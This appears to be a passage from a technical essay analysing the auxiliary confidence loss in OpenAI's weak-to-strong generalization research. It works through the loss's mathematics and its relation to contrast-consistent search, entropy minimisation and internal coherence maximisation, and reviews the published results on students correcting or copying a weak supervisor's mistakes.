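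### What happens to a single prediction

To see how the weight matters, we can suppose that training could adjust the student's prediction on one question without affecting any other. Let $f$ be the prediction, $w$ the weak label and $\hat f$ the hardened prediction, with the threshold fixed at 0.5. The student computes $f = \sigma(z)$ from a raw score $z$, called the logit. The gradient of the loss with respect to $z$ determines which way training moves $z$.

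For any fixed target $y$, the chain rule gives

$$
\frac{\partial\,\text{CE}}{\partial z} = \underbrace{\frac{f-y}{f(1-f)}}_{\partial\,\text{CE}/\partial f} \cdot \underbrace{f(1-f)}_{\partial f/\partial z} = f - y
$$

Substituting the mixed target for $y$,

$$
\frac{\partial L_{\text{conf}}}{\partial z} = f - \big[(1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha \hat f\,\big]
$$

No gradient passes through $\hat f$, because the hardened prediction stays constant as $f$ changes, except for a jump at the threshold. The released code also treats it as a constant. Wu and colleagues derive the equivalent result for any number of classes and note that the term for the model's own prediction pushes the model towards greater confidence.

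Training moves $z$ against the gradient, so $f$ rises when it is below the mixed target and falls when it is above. It comes to rest when it equals the target. But the target depends on which side of the threshold $f$ is on, which gives two possible resting points:

$$
f = (1-\alpha)\,w \quad\text{(below the threshold)}, \qquad f = (1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha \quad\text{(above it)}
$$

Suppose the weak label is 0.3, so the supervisor leans towards "incorrect", and the student starts at 0.6, leaning towards "correct".

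| Weight $\alpha$ | Target at the start | Final prediction | Student's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Incorrect |
| 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.225 | Incorrect |
| 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.825 | Correct |

With a weight of 0.75, the target is above the student's prediction, so the student becomes more confident and continues to disagree with the supervisor. With a weight of 0.25, the target is 0.475 and the prediction starts to fall. Once it crosses 0.5, the hardened prediction flips from 1 to 0, the target drops to 0.225, and the prediction keeps falling toward it. The student ends up more confident in the supervisor's answer than the supervisor was. A small weight on the confidence loss can therefore make the student imitate the supervisor more strongly on a question where they initially disagreed.

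The final answer also depends on where the student starts. With the same label of 0.3 and a weight of 0.75, a student that starts at 0.51 ends at 0.825, while one that starts at 0.49 ends at 0.075. The loss amplifies the student's existing leaning whether or not it is right, so it helps only if the student is right more often than the supervisor when they disagree.

The loss's name is slightly misleading, because it can also reduce confidence. In this example, a student at 0.95 would fall to 0.825, since the weak label still makes up a quarter of the target.

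Hardening is essential to this behaviour. Suppose the target instead included the student's unrounded probability, treated as a constant. That part of the target would pull the prediction towards its current value, which is no pull at all, and the gradient would shrink to $(1-\alpha)(f-w)$. The student would still end at the weak label, only more slowly. When Wu and colleagues tried this on images, they found that it had little effect and amounted to lowering the learning rate. (If training also differentiates through the unrounded probability, the added term becomes an entropy penalty, which the next section compares with CCS.)

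### When a weak label can change the student's answer

A student that leans towards "correct" will keep that answer as long as its upper resting point is above 0.5. That point is lowest when the weak label is 0, where it equals $\alpha$. By symmetry, the same limit applies to a student that leans towards "incorrect" and faces a weak label of 1. So when $\alpha$ is greater than 0.5, no weak label, however confident, can change the student's answer by itself.

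At lower weights, only a sufficiently confident label can do so. A student on the "correct" side switches if

$$
w < \frac{0.5-\alpha}{1-\alpha}
$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$, a weak label pulls the combined target for the strong model's predicted class below 0.5 if it gives that class a probability below about 0.44. The limit falls to 0.33 at $\alpha = 0.25$ and 0.17 at $\alpha = 0.4$, so as $\alpha$ rises, the least confident weak labels are the first to stop having this effect.

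The smaller students, whose weight stops at 0.5, are much less protected than the largest ones, whose weight reaches 0.75. If the supervisor gives a label of 0.02, a smaller student's upper resting point is 0.51, so a slight disturbance could push its prediction across the threshold. At a weight of 0.75, the upper resting point is never below 0.75.

Results from noisy image labels are consistent with a turning point at one half. Arazo and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing 80% of the labels with random ones. Ordinary cross-entropy gave a final accuracy of 25.3%, and adding the network's hardened prediction with a fixed weight of 0.2 gave only 25.7%. They then set the weight separately for each image, using an estimate of the probability that its label was wrong, so that the network's prediction could outweigh a label that was likely to be wrong. Accuracy rose to 64.2%.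 This supports the derivation only indirectly, because their method also identifies which labels to distrust, whereas Burns and colleagues apply the same weight to every example in a batch.

When the maximum weight is 0.75, the weight during the warm-up is $0.75 \times s/0.2$ after a fraction $s$ of training. It reaches 0.5 about 13% of the way through training. Training lasts at most two epochs (passes through the data), so by then the student has seen at most about 27% of its weakly labelled examples. When it sees the rest, their labels alone can no longer overturn its answers. The smaller students reach a weight of 0.5, their maximum, at 20% of training.

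### What the derivation leaves out

The derivation treats each question separately, but a real student uses the same parameters for all of them, so an update on one question also changes its predictions on similar ones. Many weak labels together can therefore flip a prediction that no single label could. Suppose the student gives one answer a probability of 0.55, while both it and the supervisor classify many similar answers as wrong. Training on those similar answers could push the first probability below the threshold, and the confidence loss would then reinforce the new prediction.

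Sharing parameters across examples can also help a student resist bad labels. Reed and colleagues gave their digit classifier's own predictions a weight of only 0.2, so the network should have learnt each wrong label if it had trained on that image long enough. Their method still made the classifier much more robust to corrupted labels. What the network learnt from correctly labelled images presumably carried over to the mislabelled ones, and the mixed target weakened the pull of the wrong labels. However, a low weight did almost nothing in the experiment by Arazo and colleagues.

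Most predictions will not reach their resting points, because the student trains directly on each question at most twice in two epochs. The resting points show the direction of each update, but they are poor forecasts of the student's final probabilities.

The threshold also changes with the batch. If half the predictions in a batch are above 0.8, then $t$ is 0.8 or higher. At $t = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.75$, a weak label below 0.2 pulls the upper target below the threshold, so it can overturn a "correct" hardened prediction. To prevent weak labels from overturning hardened predictions in either direction, $\alpha$ must exceed both $t$ and $1-t$. For the largest students, this holds while the threshold stays between 0.25 and 0.75, but for the smaller ones, any departure from 0.5 allows some weak labels to overturn hardened predictions. A hardened prediction can also flip when the student's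 probability has not changed, because the other questions in its batch are different.

Finally, Burns and colleagues use early stopping in their language tasks. During training, they measure how often the student agrees with weak labels on held-out examples, and use this score to decide when to stop. Correctly disagreeing with the supervisor lowers the student's score. The weak supervisor can therefore influence which version of the student is kept, even after its training labels no longer have much effect on individual answers.

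### When the weak labels matter most

The schedule suggests that weak labels matter most early in training, when the student learns the task from them and they can still reverse its answers. Later, they mainly affect how confident the student becomes in answers it has already chosen. This is an inference from the formula, and shared parameters could weaken it considerably. With a maximum of 0.75, each weak label still makes up between a quarter and a half of its target after the auxiliary loss's weight passes 0.5. Over a full run, about 69% of the total weight given to weak labels comes after that point.

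An experiment could test this inference by training a student normally until the weight passes 0.5, then replacing all remaining weak labels with an uninformative 0.5. If the inference is right, the student's accuracy should barely change. The order of the examples should also matter, because a run of badly labelled questions would do more damage early in training than near the end.

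## What the auxiliary loss shares with contrast-consistent search

The auxiliary confidence loss shares a purpose with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which is to get at what a model already knows. Both also reward a model for committing to an answer, and Burns is the first author of both papers. But the loss takes its formula from older work on missing and unreliable labels, so it doesn't appear to be just CCS with labels added.

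### The case for a link

Burns co-wrote both the contrast-consistent search paper and the weak-to-strong paper, but that is weak evidence about where the loss came from. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike, a co-author of the weak-to-strong paper, credits Burns with proposing the whole line of research but doesn't say who thought of the loss. When Burns and Izmailov presented the work to OpenAI's online forum in February 2024, Izmailov explained the loss and spoke of it as the group's idea.

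The shared aim is better evidence of a link between the auxiliary loss and CCS. With CCS, Burns and colleagues wanted to recover what a model knows, separately from what it outputs. In the weak-to-strong paper, Burns and colleagues justify the loss similarly, as a way to pull the student towards what the pretrained model already knows, so that the student learns what the supervisor intended without copying the supervisor's mistakes. At the forum, Burns described the goal as making a model honest. But the entire weak-to-strong project has this aim, including the paper's method for chess, which trains a chain of gradually larger models, each on labels from the one before, and is nothing like CCS.

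CCS trains a linear probe, and the auxiliary confidence loss also first succeeded on linear probes. Early in the project, Burns and colleagues froze the supervisor and the student, trained only a new output layer for each, and saw the loss help. They used probes because the experiments ran much faster than finetuning and showed similar trends. The probes learnt from labels in the ordinary way, without contrast pairs. The chain of models also first succeeded on probes, so the choice of probes is better evidence of how the team worked than of where the loss came from.

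The weak-to-strong paper extends the reasoning behind CCS from one property to several, listing properties that the desired answers should have and that researchers might measure without knowing the correct answers. The student should be able to disagree with the supervisor when the supervisor is wrong, which Burns and colleagues say the auxiliary loss may capture. The answers should come naturally to the model, so that training doesn't need to change it much. They should also be consistent, in basic logic or across many differently worded prompts.

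In an online discussion of CCS in late 2022, Burns had described a similar plan, which was to combine enough such properties that only the truth would have them all. Another researcher said the method would be more likely to work if it also used whatever labels were available. The auxiliary confidence loss is one way to do that, although there is no evidence that the exchange inspired it.

Even on this reading, CCS and the loss are related, but neither comes from the other. The list presents disagreement and consistency as separate items. Leike similarly lists weak-to-strong training and logical consistency as separate ways to check a model's claims. The hope is that a model that passes enough different checks is either telling the truth or lying with extraordinary consistency.

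### The relatives that the authors name

Burns and colleagues describe the loss in an appendix, where they compare it to entropy minimisation, pseudo-labels and bootstrapping for noisy labels. They don't mention CCS there, although it would have been the natural place to do so.

Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio proposed entropy minimisation in 2004 for partly labelled datasets. The model fits the labelled examples as usual, and an extra loss term penalises the entropy of its predictions on the unlabelled ones. Entropy measures uncertainty, so for a yes-or-no question it is highest at a probability of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. The method assumes that the classes form separate clusters. A boundary that cuts through a cluster leaves many predictions near 0.5, and the penalty moves the boundary towards a region with few examples.

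Pseudo-labels, which Dong-Hyun Lee introduced in 2013, have a similar effect by a cruder method. The model labels each unlabelled example with the class it predicts as most probable, then trains on that label as if it were correct. Lee gave these labels little weight at first and increased it during training, which resembles the warm-up of the auxiliary loss.

Reed and colleagues' bootstrapping method for noisy labels, described in the previous section, applies the same idea to examples that already have labels. It is the closest match because the auxiliary confidence loss is its version with hardened predictions, modified so that the threshold depends on the batch and the weight rises during training.

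The paper mentions CCS once, in a survey of related work on eliciting what models know. Burns co-wrote both papers, so the appendix would probably cite CCS if it had supplied the formula. Burns and Izmailov don't mention CCS in their talks either. A few days before the paper's release, Burns called the loss very similar to self-training. At the forum, Izmailov explained that in naive finetuning, a student that minimises its loss perfectly will reproduce the supervisor. The remedy was to let the student follow its own prediction when it already has a good idea of the task, and the argument for this does not depend on CCS.

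### Four ways to reward confidence

The auxiliary loss is mathematically similar to the confidence term in CCS. Suppose a CCS probe is perfectly consistent, so that its probabilities for a statement and its negation are $p$ and $1-p$, and let $m$ be the smaller of the two. The CCS confidence term is then $m^2$. Entropy also depends only on $m$, as does a squared penalty, $-(p-0.5)^2$, that Burns and colleagues tried. The hardened term of the auxiliary loss also depends only on $m$ if the threshold is 0.5, because cross-entropy to the model's own rounded answer is then $-\log(1-m)$.

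| Penalty | In terms of $m$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.7$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS confidence term | $m^2$ | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Entropy | $-m\ln m-(1-m)\ln(1-m)$ | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Squared penalty | $-(0.5-m)^2$ | 0 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Hardened term | $-\ln(1-m)$ | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

All four fall steadily as the prediction moves away from 0.5, so the same predictions are best under all four. They differ in how strongly they push a prediction towards 0 or 1. The next table gives the size of each gradient with respect to the logit $z$.

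| Penalty | Just above 0.5 | $p=0.7$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS confidence term | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Entropy | 0 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Squared penalty | 0 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Hardened term | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The curves of entropy and the squared penalty against $p$ have a rounded top at 0.5, where the slope is zero, so these terms barely affect predictions near 0.5. The hardened term and the CCS term both have a sharp peak there. The hardened term pushes hardest on the least certain predictions, and the CCS term pushes half as hard at 0.5. Entropy has its greatest effect on predictions that are already fairly confident, around 0.82, and above about 0.78 it pushes harder than the hardened term.

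This matters because in weak-to-strong training the reward for confidence competes with the weak label. In the earlier example of a student at 0.6 and a weak label of 0.3, suppose the confidence penalty has a weight of 0.75 and the label 0.25. The label pulls the logit down with a force of 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.075. The hardened term pushes it up with a force of 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30, so the student keeps its answer. Entropy pushes up with a force of only 0.073, slightly less than the label's pull, so the student drifts below 0.5, where entropy also starts pushing it towards the supervisor's answer. The squared penalty's upward push is weaker still, at 0.036.

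The CCS term would give the stronger push, at 0.14. The auxiliary loss therefore treats hesitant disagreement more like CCS than like entropy minimisation, which "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" cites. I would not infer from this that the loss was derived from CCS, because pseudo-labels with a threshold of 0.5 give exactly the same formula as the hardened term.

The comparison also depends on a threshold of 0.5. If the threshold is the batch median, the hardened term can push a prediction of 0.6 down instead of up.

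### The alternatives that OpenAI tried

Burns and colleagues tested both smoother penalties, the squared penalty and entropy. Both helped in early experiments with linear probes, but in full finetuning they generally did worse than the hardened term. (The paper prints the entropy penalty with its sign reversed, which would reward a prediction of 0.5. Given the stated aim, this is presumably a slip.) Burns and colleagues don't explain the difference. A plausible reason is that the smoother penalties are flat at 0.5, so they have too little gradient near that point to offset a wrong label, but nobody has tested this directly.

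The penalties did harm when one class was much more common than the other, or when the experimenters left out the step that balances the hardened predictions. A model can easily become confident by giving every question the same answer, and unbalanced labels already push it toward doing so.

They also tried a product loss, which multiplies the student's probability for each class by the supervisor's and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a student prediction $f$ and a weak label $w$, the target is

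$$
y = \frac{wf}{wf+(1-w)(1-f)}
$$

and training treats it as a constant. This beat naive finetuning consistently on two language tasks but did poorly compared with the auxiliary confidence loss. The formula suggests why. In terms of logits, the target is the student's logit plus the supervisor's. If the student is at 0.9 and the weak label is 0.3, the target is 0.79, so the pull towards the supervisor is 0.11, compared with 0.6 under naive finetuning. Confident disagreement becomes much cheaper. But the target always lies on the supervisor's side of the student's prediction, so on a single question, enough training would still bring the student round to the supervisor's answer.

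Replacing the product with a geometric mean gave no improvement. The target's logit is then the average of the two logits, and the student stops changing only when its prediction equals the weak label, as in naive finetuning. The product loss has the advantage of needing no threshold from the rest of the batch, so Burns and colleagues thought it might suit text generation tasks.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" came closest to the consistency term in CCS when it tested a consistency loss for paraphrases. The student model reworded each input, and the loss penalised it for answering the two versions differently. This brought no improvement on the selected datasets, but the result doesn't rule out a benefit from the kind of consistency that CCS uses. A student can answer both versions the same way by calling every input "correct", or by copying a supervisor that makes the same mistakes on both.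 CCS uses a statement and its negation, which should have opposite answers, and this excludes the first shortcut. The paper reports no trial with such contrast pairs.

Burns and colleagues also used confidence to select examples, training the student on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were around 60% accurate, but not once they reached 70% to 80%. They also tried stronger weight decay, dropout, updating only a small set of added parameters, averaging the weights over training, and a loss designed to tolerate label noise, but none of these helped. They didn't tune any of these methods thoroughly, so the failures are only weak evidence against each one. Still, rewarding the student's own answers worked where these ordinary ways of limiting overfitting failed.

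### What took the place of each part of CCS

CCS cannot determine which answers count as true, but the student can learn this from the weak labels. Even a supervisor with 60% accuracy agrees with the correct assignment of true and false on 60% of questions and with the reversed assignment on only 40%.

The labels also tie the student's confidence to the task. If the weight on the hardened term were 1, the labels would have no influence. A student could then answer according to whether each question had an even number of letters, and its loss would be zero if that split every batch in half. Farquhar and colleagues raised this objection against CCS, and it applies equally to the hardened term on its own. Using labels solves this problem but reintroduces the supervisor's mistakes, which CCS avoids by using no labels.

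CCS relies on its consistency term to prevent one-sided answers, while the auxiliary loss relies on its median threshold. Burns and colleagues used a method similar to this threshold in the CCS paper to calibrate zero-shot prompting, which raised its average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. This is a small, concrete similarity between the two papers, but Burns and colleagues had adapted the method from earlier work on prompting, so it is hardly specific to CCS.

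The median threshold is a weaker check than consistency. It constrains only the totals for a batch, so a student could accept two contradictory answers to one question and reject both answers to another. The training data would often have allowed a stricter check, because Burns and colleagues kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each question when they converted multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no examples. Many questions therefore came with answers that could not both be right, but the loss treated them as unrelated examples.

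### Consistency without weak labels

In 2025, Wen and colleagues, including Burns and Leike, who were by then at Anthropic, introduced a method that does use rival answers in this way, called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It is the self-labelling method that failed on the poems about the sun. They explicitly discuss CCS as a leading earlier method, accept the criticism that many features besides truth can satisfy logical consistency, and offer a second requirement to address it. They also describe ICM as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervision altogether.

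The new requirement is mutual predictability. Given a set $D$ of questions $x_i$ with proposed labels $y_i$, the method hides one label at a time, shows the pretrained model all the other labelled examples, and measures the probability it gives to the hidden label:

$$
P(D)=\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}\big)
$$

The total is high when the labels follow a single pattern that the model can pick up from examples. Labelling answers by mathematical correctness should score well, while labelling them by whether a letter count is odd or even should score badly, because the model would struggle to infer that rule. CCS scores each pair separately, with no equivalent requirement, and relies on the structure of the activations to favour truth.

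Mutual predictability has its own shortcut, since a set in which every label is "True" is very easy to predict. ICM therefore subtracts a penalty $I(D)$ that counts contradictions:

$$
U(D)=\lambda\,P(D)-I(D)
$$

The rules are that two different answers to a question can't both be true, and that if response A is better than response B, then B can't be better than A. Wen and colleagues usually set the weight $\lambda$ to 50. At that weight, a gain of just 0.04 in total log-probability offsets a contradiction, even though the count includes each contradictory pair twice. They found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so they added a separate step to repair them.

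Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method searches for a good set, starting with about eight randomly labelled examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label that is most likely under the model given the other labelled examples, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the new label if the score rises. It may also keep a label that lowers the score, with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on, which helps it recover from poor early choices. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA, the dataset of common misconceptions, dropped only moderately.

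This robustness also shows how ICM deals with the question of which group is true, which CCS leaves open. The labels are words in a prompt, and the pretrained model has already learnt how people use "True" and "False". When the task is to compare two responses, reversing every label creates no contradictions, but the model assigns the reversed set a lower probability.

Wen and colleagues compared the resulting accuracy with the accuracy of CCS and of finetuning on the dataset's labels. Those labels were correct answers for the first two tasks and individual crowdworkers' judgements for the third.

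| Task | CCS | ICM | Labels from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

ICM comes within about a point of training on correct labels and does better than training on the crowdworkers' labels. It also beats CCS by a large margin, even though the CCS figures are for the best layer and the better of the two assignments. That margin doesn't show how much the new objective helps by itself, however, because CCS trains a probe on a frozen model and ICM finetunes the model. In the weak-to-strong experiments, that difference alone made a ten-point difference with correct labels. It could explain much of the gap on mathematics but not the 28-point gap on TruthfulQA.

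Without the consistency rules, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, but on the comparison of responses the search almost always collapsed into giving every example the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability is the more important of the two requirements and that consistency mainly prevents such collapses. The median threshold prevents the same collapse in the auxiliary confidence loss. Both methods also need something other than consistency to identify the concept, and the auxiliary loss uses the weak labels for this while the search uses the pretrained model's predictions.

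*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a later theoretical paper, treats both ICM and iterated pseudo-labelling as ways of increasing coherence, the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours under the pretrained model. On this view, coherence acts as a regulariser that favours the answers that are simplest to describe given what the model learnt in pretraining. The auxiliary loss is loosely similar, since it also uses the student's existing tendencies to limit how closely the student fits flawed labels.

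Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used ICM to train a full assistant. An early version of their paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, reported that an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku beat a counterpart trained with human supervision. The revised paper repeats the test on Claude 4 Sonnet. The team used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and then trained the assistant against that reward model. The assistant matched its human-supervised counterpart on average, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they measure agreement with the company's existing standards, and people might have ranked the two assistants differently.

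## The original evidence for useful disagreement

The auxiliary confidence loss penalizes a student less for disagreeing with its supervisor, which helps only if the student is usually right when the two disagree. Burns and colleagues measured how accurate their students were and how often they repeated the supervisor's mistakes, two measurements that are related by simple arithmetic.

### When disagreement is useful

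Let $s$ be the weak supervisor's accuracy on the test questions. Let $a$ be how often the student agrees with the supervisor on questions the supervisor gets right, and $b$ how often it agrees on questions the supervisor gets wrong. If every question has only two possible answers, a student that rejects a wrong answer must give the right one, so

$$
\text{student accuracy} = s\,a + (1-s)(1-b)
$$

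The overall student-supervisor agreement is $s\,a + (1-s)\,b$. Subtracting $s$ from the student's accuracy gives its gain over the supervisor:

$$
\text{gain} = \underbrace{(1-s)(1-b)}_{\text{mistakes corrected}} - \underbrace{s\,(1-a)}_{\text{correct answers lost}}
$$

Disagreement is useful when this gain is positive, which happens exactly when the student is right in more than half of the disagreements. Here are three possible students of a supervisor with 70% accuracy:

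| $a$ | $b$ | Overall agreement | Disagreements in which the student is right | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 84.5% | 77% | 78.5% |
| 0.93 | 0.3 | 74.1% | 81% | 86.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | 74.0% | 46% | 68.0% |

Two of these students agree with the supervisor on about 74% of questions, yet one reaches 86.1% accuracy and the other does worse than the supervisor. Low agreement alone is therefore not evidence of success. High agreement does limit how much a student can improve on the supervisor, because the gain can't exceed the share of questions on which they disagree. A student that agrees with this supervisor 95% of the time can score at most 75%.

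Disagreement also becomes riskier as the supervisor improves, because there are more right answers to lose and fewer mistakes to correct. If the supervisor is 70% accurate, a student that gets wrong 1% of the questions the supervisor got right must correct 2.3% of the supervisor's mistakes to break even. If the supervisor is 90% accurate, the student must correct 9% of them.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also separate correctly labelled examples from incorrectly labelled ones, and call a student's improvement on its training labels "pseudolabel correction". They show that this correction need not happen, using an example in which the supervisor is a crude rule that calls a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only weighs individual words can reproduce the rule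 exactly, so $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and the gain is zero. But a linear probe on a pretrained language model's representations, trained on the rule's labels, did better than the rule.

With more than two possible answers, a student can reject a wrong answer and still give another wrong one. *Distilling Directional Verification* (2026) uses a version of the formula that covers this case. If the student answers correctly on $F$ questions with wrong labels and incorrectly on $L$ questions with correct labels, its accuracy gain over the labels is $(F-L)/n$, where $n$ is the total number of questions. In one of the paper's experiments, only 53.6% of the labels were correct, and the students reproduced about 97.7% of all the labels. They must therefore have copied at least about 95% of the wrong ones, which left almost no room for improvement.

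### The models and datasets

In 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's strongest public model, Burns and colleagues used it as their largest student, with smaller models from the same family as supervisors and as other students. They call some of these models "GPT-2-level" or "GPT-3.5-level" for comparison, but GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 themselves were not in the series. The 22 yes-or-no datasets cover ethics, common sense, sentiment, reading comprehension and whether one sentence follows from another. Where one class made up more than 55% of a dataset, the researchers randomly removed examples from that class until the classes were equal.

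The researchers tuned their methods only on the smaller models and eight of the datasets. They didn't use GPT-4 or the other 14 datasets for tuning, which makes it less likely that the results come from settings that happened to suit the test. This protection is incomplete because they checked students against correct answers many times while developing the methods, and their overall medians include the eight tuning datasets. They also hid the datasets' names in their plots for confidentiality, so an outsider can't tell which tasks the loss helped and which it harmed.

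### Results by model size

Naive finetuning already worked fairly well on the language tasks. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was above 20% even with very weak supervisors and much larger students, and it was often above 50% for the largest students.

The auxiliary confidence loss helped most where the gap between the models was widest. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. If the supervisor scored 60% and the strong ceiling were 90%, a PGR of 25% would put the student at 67.5%, and a PGR of 80% would put it at 84%. Per 100 questions, the student's corrections of its supervisor would outnumber its new errors by 7.5 in the first case and by 24 in the second. The second case would therefore require the student to disagree with its supervisor on at least 24 of every 100 questions.

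This is the best case, and the improvement is smaller against a different baseline. In the paper's introduction, Burns and colleagues write that when a GPT-2-level model supervises GPT-4, naive finetuning typically recovers about half the gap, and adding the confidence loss raises this to nearly 80%. That is an improvement of about 30 points instead of 55. The two baselines presumably refer to different supervisors, since the lower one is for the smallest supervisor. In OpenAI's announcement, Burns and colleagues placed the resulting model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on these tasks, well short of GPT-4.

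On many datasets, students trained with the loss recovered nearly all of the strong model's performance, even with the smallest supervisors. But smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than with naive finetuning. The loss also helped little or did harm when the supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. These failures make sense given the formula for the gain. A student that is barely better than its supervisor can't correct many mistakes without losing almost as many correct answers, so reinforcing its own predictions is almost as likely to hurt as to help.

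The loss did best with the largest models, whose knowledge was already easy to extract. On seven of the tasks, Burns and colleagues tried putting five labelled examples in the prompt instead of finetuning the model. With correct labels, prompting worked poorly for most model sizes, but for the largest models it rivalled finetuning on many tasks. With weak labels, the largest models did about as well as naively finetuned ones, and sometimes better. Finetuning with the confidence loss still generally beat prompting with weak labels.

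One possible reason is what Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. The student's pretraining data probably included text much like the test questions, along with good answers written by people. For example, it very likely contained simple science questions similar to those in one of the datasets. A method that reinforces the student's own answers benefits from this, and might do worse on questions that no human has answered in writing.

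### Fewer copied mistakes

After naive finetuning, students often agreed with their supervisors, in many cases noticeably more often than the supervisors were right. A perfect student would agree exactly as often as its supervisor is right, because it would accept every correct answer and reject every mistake. If agreement is higher than that, the mistakes the student shares with its supervisor outnumber the correct answers it rejects. Burns and colleagues found this pattern on the language tasks, chess and the data used to train ChatGPT.

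A student can make the same mistake as its supervisor without copying it, since some questions are hard for both models. A student trained on correct labels would also get some of these questions wrong, so its rate of shared mistakes would be a good baseline for measuring imitation. The published plots instead compare naive finetuning with the confidence loss. This is still useful because the same student finds the same questions hard under either method, so a difference in the rate of shared mistakes between the methods is better evidence of copying than the rate under either one.

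That difference was substantial. The loss significantly reduced overall agreement, mostly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In terms of the formula, the main change was a lower $b$. In a handful of the most successful settings, students agreed with their supervisors less often than they were right. Burns and colleagues describe such students as fitting the true concept better than the labels they trained on. The formulas give a more precise reading, because

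$$
\text{accuracy} - \text{agreement} = (1-s)(1-2b)
$$

This is positive exactly when $b$ is below 0.5. In those settings, then, the student rejected more than half of its supervisor's mistakes.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), a theoretical paper, interprets these plots as showing that the loss improves the student by reducing its agreement with the supervisor. For yes-or-no questions, this is partly true by definition. The values of $a$ and $b$ determine the student's accuracy, so a student that copies fewer mistakes and loses no correct answers must be more accurate. The agreement measurements are informative because they show where the improvement came from. The student could also have improved by accepting more of the supervisor's correct answers, which would have raised agreement.

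Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes even without the auxiliary loss. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because a larger model should fit any set of labels more easily, including wrong ones. They suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when finetuning data is limited. The loss helped most with the large students, which already copied least, and slightly harmed the small students, which copied more. This pattern is expected if the loss amplifies a student's existing leanings, as the derivation for a single prediction suggested.

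### Overfitting to the supervisor

Overfitting usually means a model memorises its training examples and then does worse on new ones. A student of a weak supervisor can also overfit by learning the general pattern of the supervisor's mistakes. It will then repeat those mistakes on new questions, and this can happen before it finishes its first pass through the training data.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a small, controlled example. A weak model trained on 5,000 correctly labelled examples supplied 20,000 labels for a stronger student. The student soon reached nearly perfect test accuracy, while its agreement with the weak labels stayed close to the weak model's own accuracy, as one would expect if it had learnt the real task. As training continued, the student fitted the weak labels better and its test accuracy fell.

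Burns and colleagues saw similar curves with language models. When supervisor and student were close in size, the student's accuracy typically rose throughout training. When the gap in size was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first pass through the data.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" measured the damage from overfitting to the weak labels by finding the point in training when each student was most accurate against the correct answers. The paper calls this cheating because the correct answers are unknown in a real application. The normal method was to stop according to agreement with held-out weak labels. Across all model pairs on the language tasks, stopping at the best point gave a PGR about 10 points higher than the normal method and about 15 points higher than training to the end.

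For pairs with a large gap, stopping at the best moment beat the normal method by about 15 points under naive finetuning, but by only about 5 points with the confidence loss. Stopping at the wrong time therefore did much less harm with the confidence loss. Some of the remaining 5 points may not be real, because measured accuracy fluctuates during training and picking the highest value tends to pick a lucky one, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge.

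Less overfitting late in training probably can't explain most of the improvement at the largest gap. If naive finetuning recovers about 25% there, and stopping at the best point would add about 15 points, the total is 40%, half of what the auxiliary loss achieved. This calculation is rough, because the 15 points are a median over many pairs of models and the 25% comes from one pair. Still, it suggests that the auxiliary loss raised the students' best accuracy as well as limiting the later decline.

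### Chess puzzles and ChatGPT preferences

The evidence for the loss comes almost entirely from the yes-or-no language tasks. Burns and colleagues also studied chess puzzles and the human comparisons used to train ChatGPT, and different methods worked best on each.

| Setting | PGR with naive finetuning | Auxiliary confidence loss | Best method reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 20%, often above 50% for the largest students | Median of nearly 80% at the largest gap | Auxiliary confidence loss |
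| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | No result reported | Chain of gradually larger models |
| ChatGPT preferences | About 10% | Did not work, no figures reported | Extra training on the text of the conversations |

In the chess experiments, the model had to write the best move in a position, and the weak labels were the supervisor's own moves. The confidence loss doesn't transfer easily to this format because its threshold divides a batch into two equal groups, and no such split exists when every position has its own list of legal moves. Burns and colleagues consider this balancing practical only for classification with few classes. The chain of models helped because naive finetuning worked well on chess when the gap was small and badly when it was large, so several small steps did better than one big one. On the language tasks, the chain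 brought only small improvements in early experiments.

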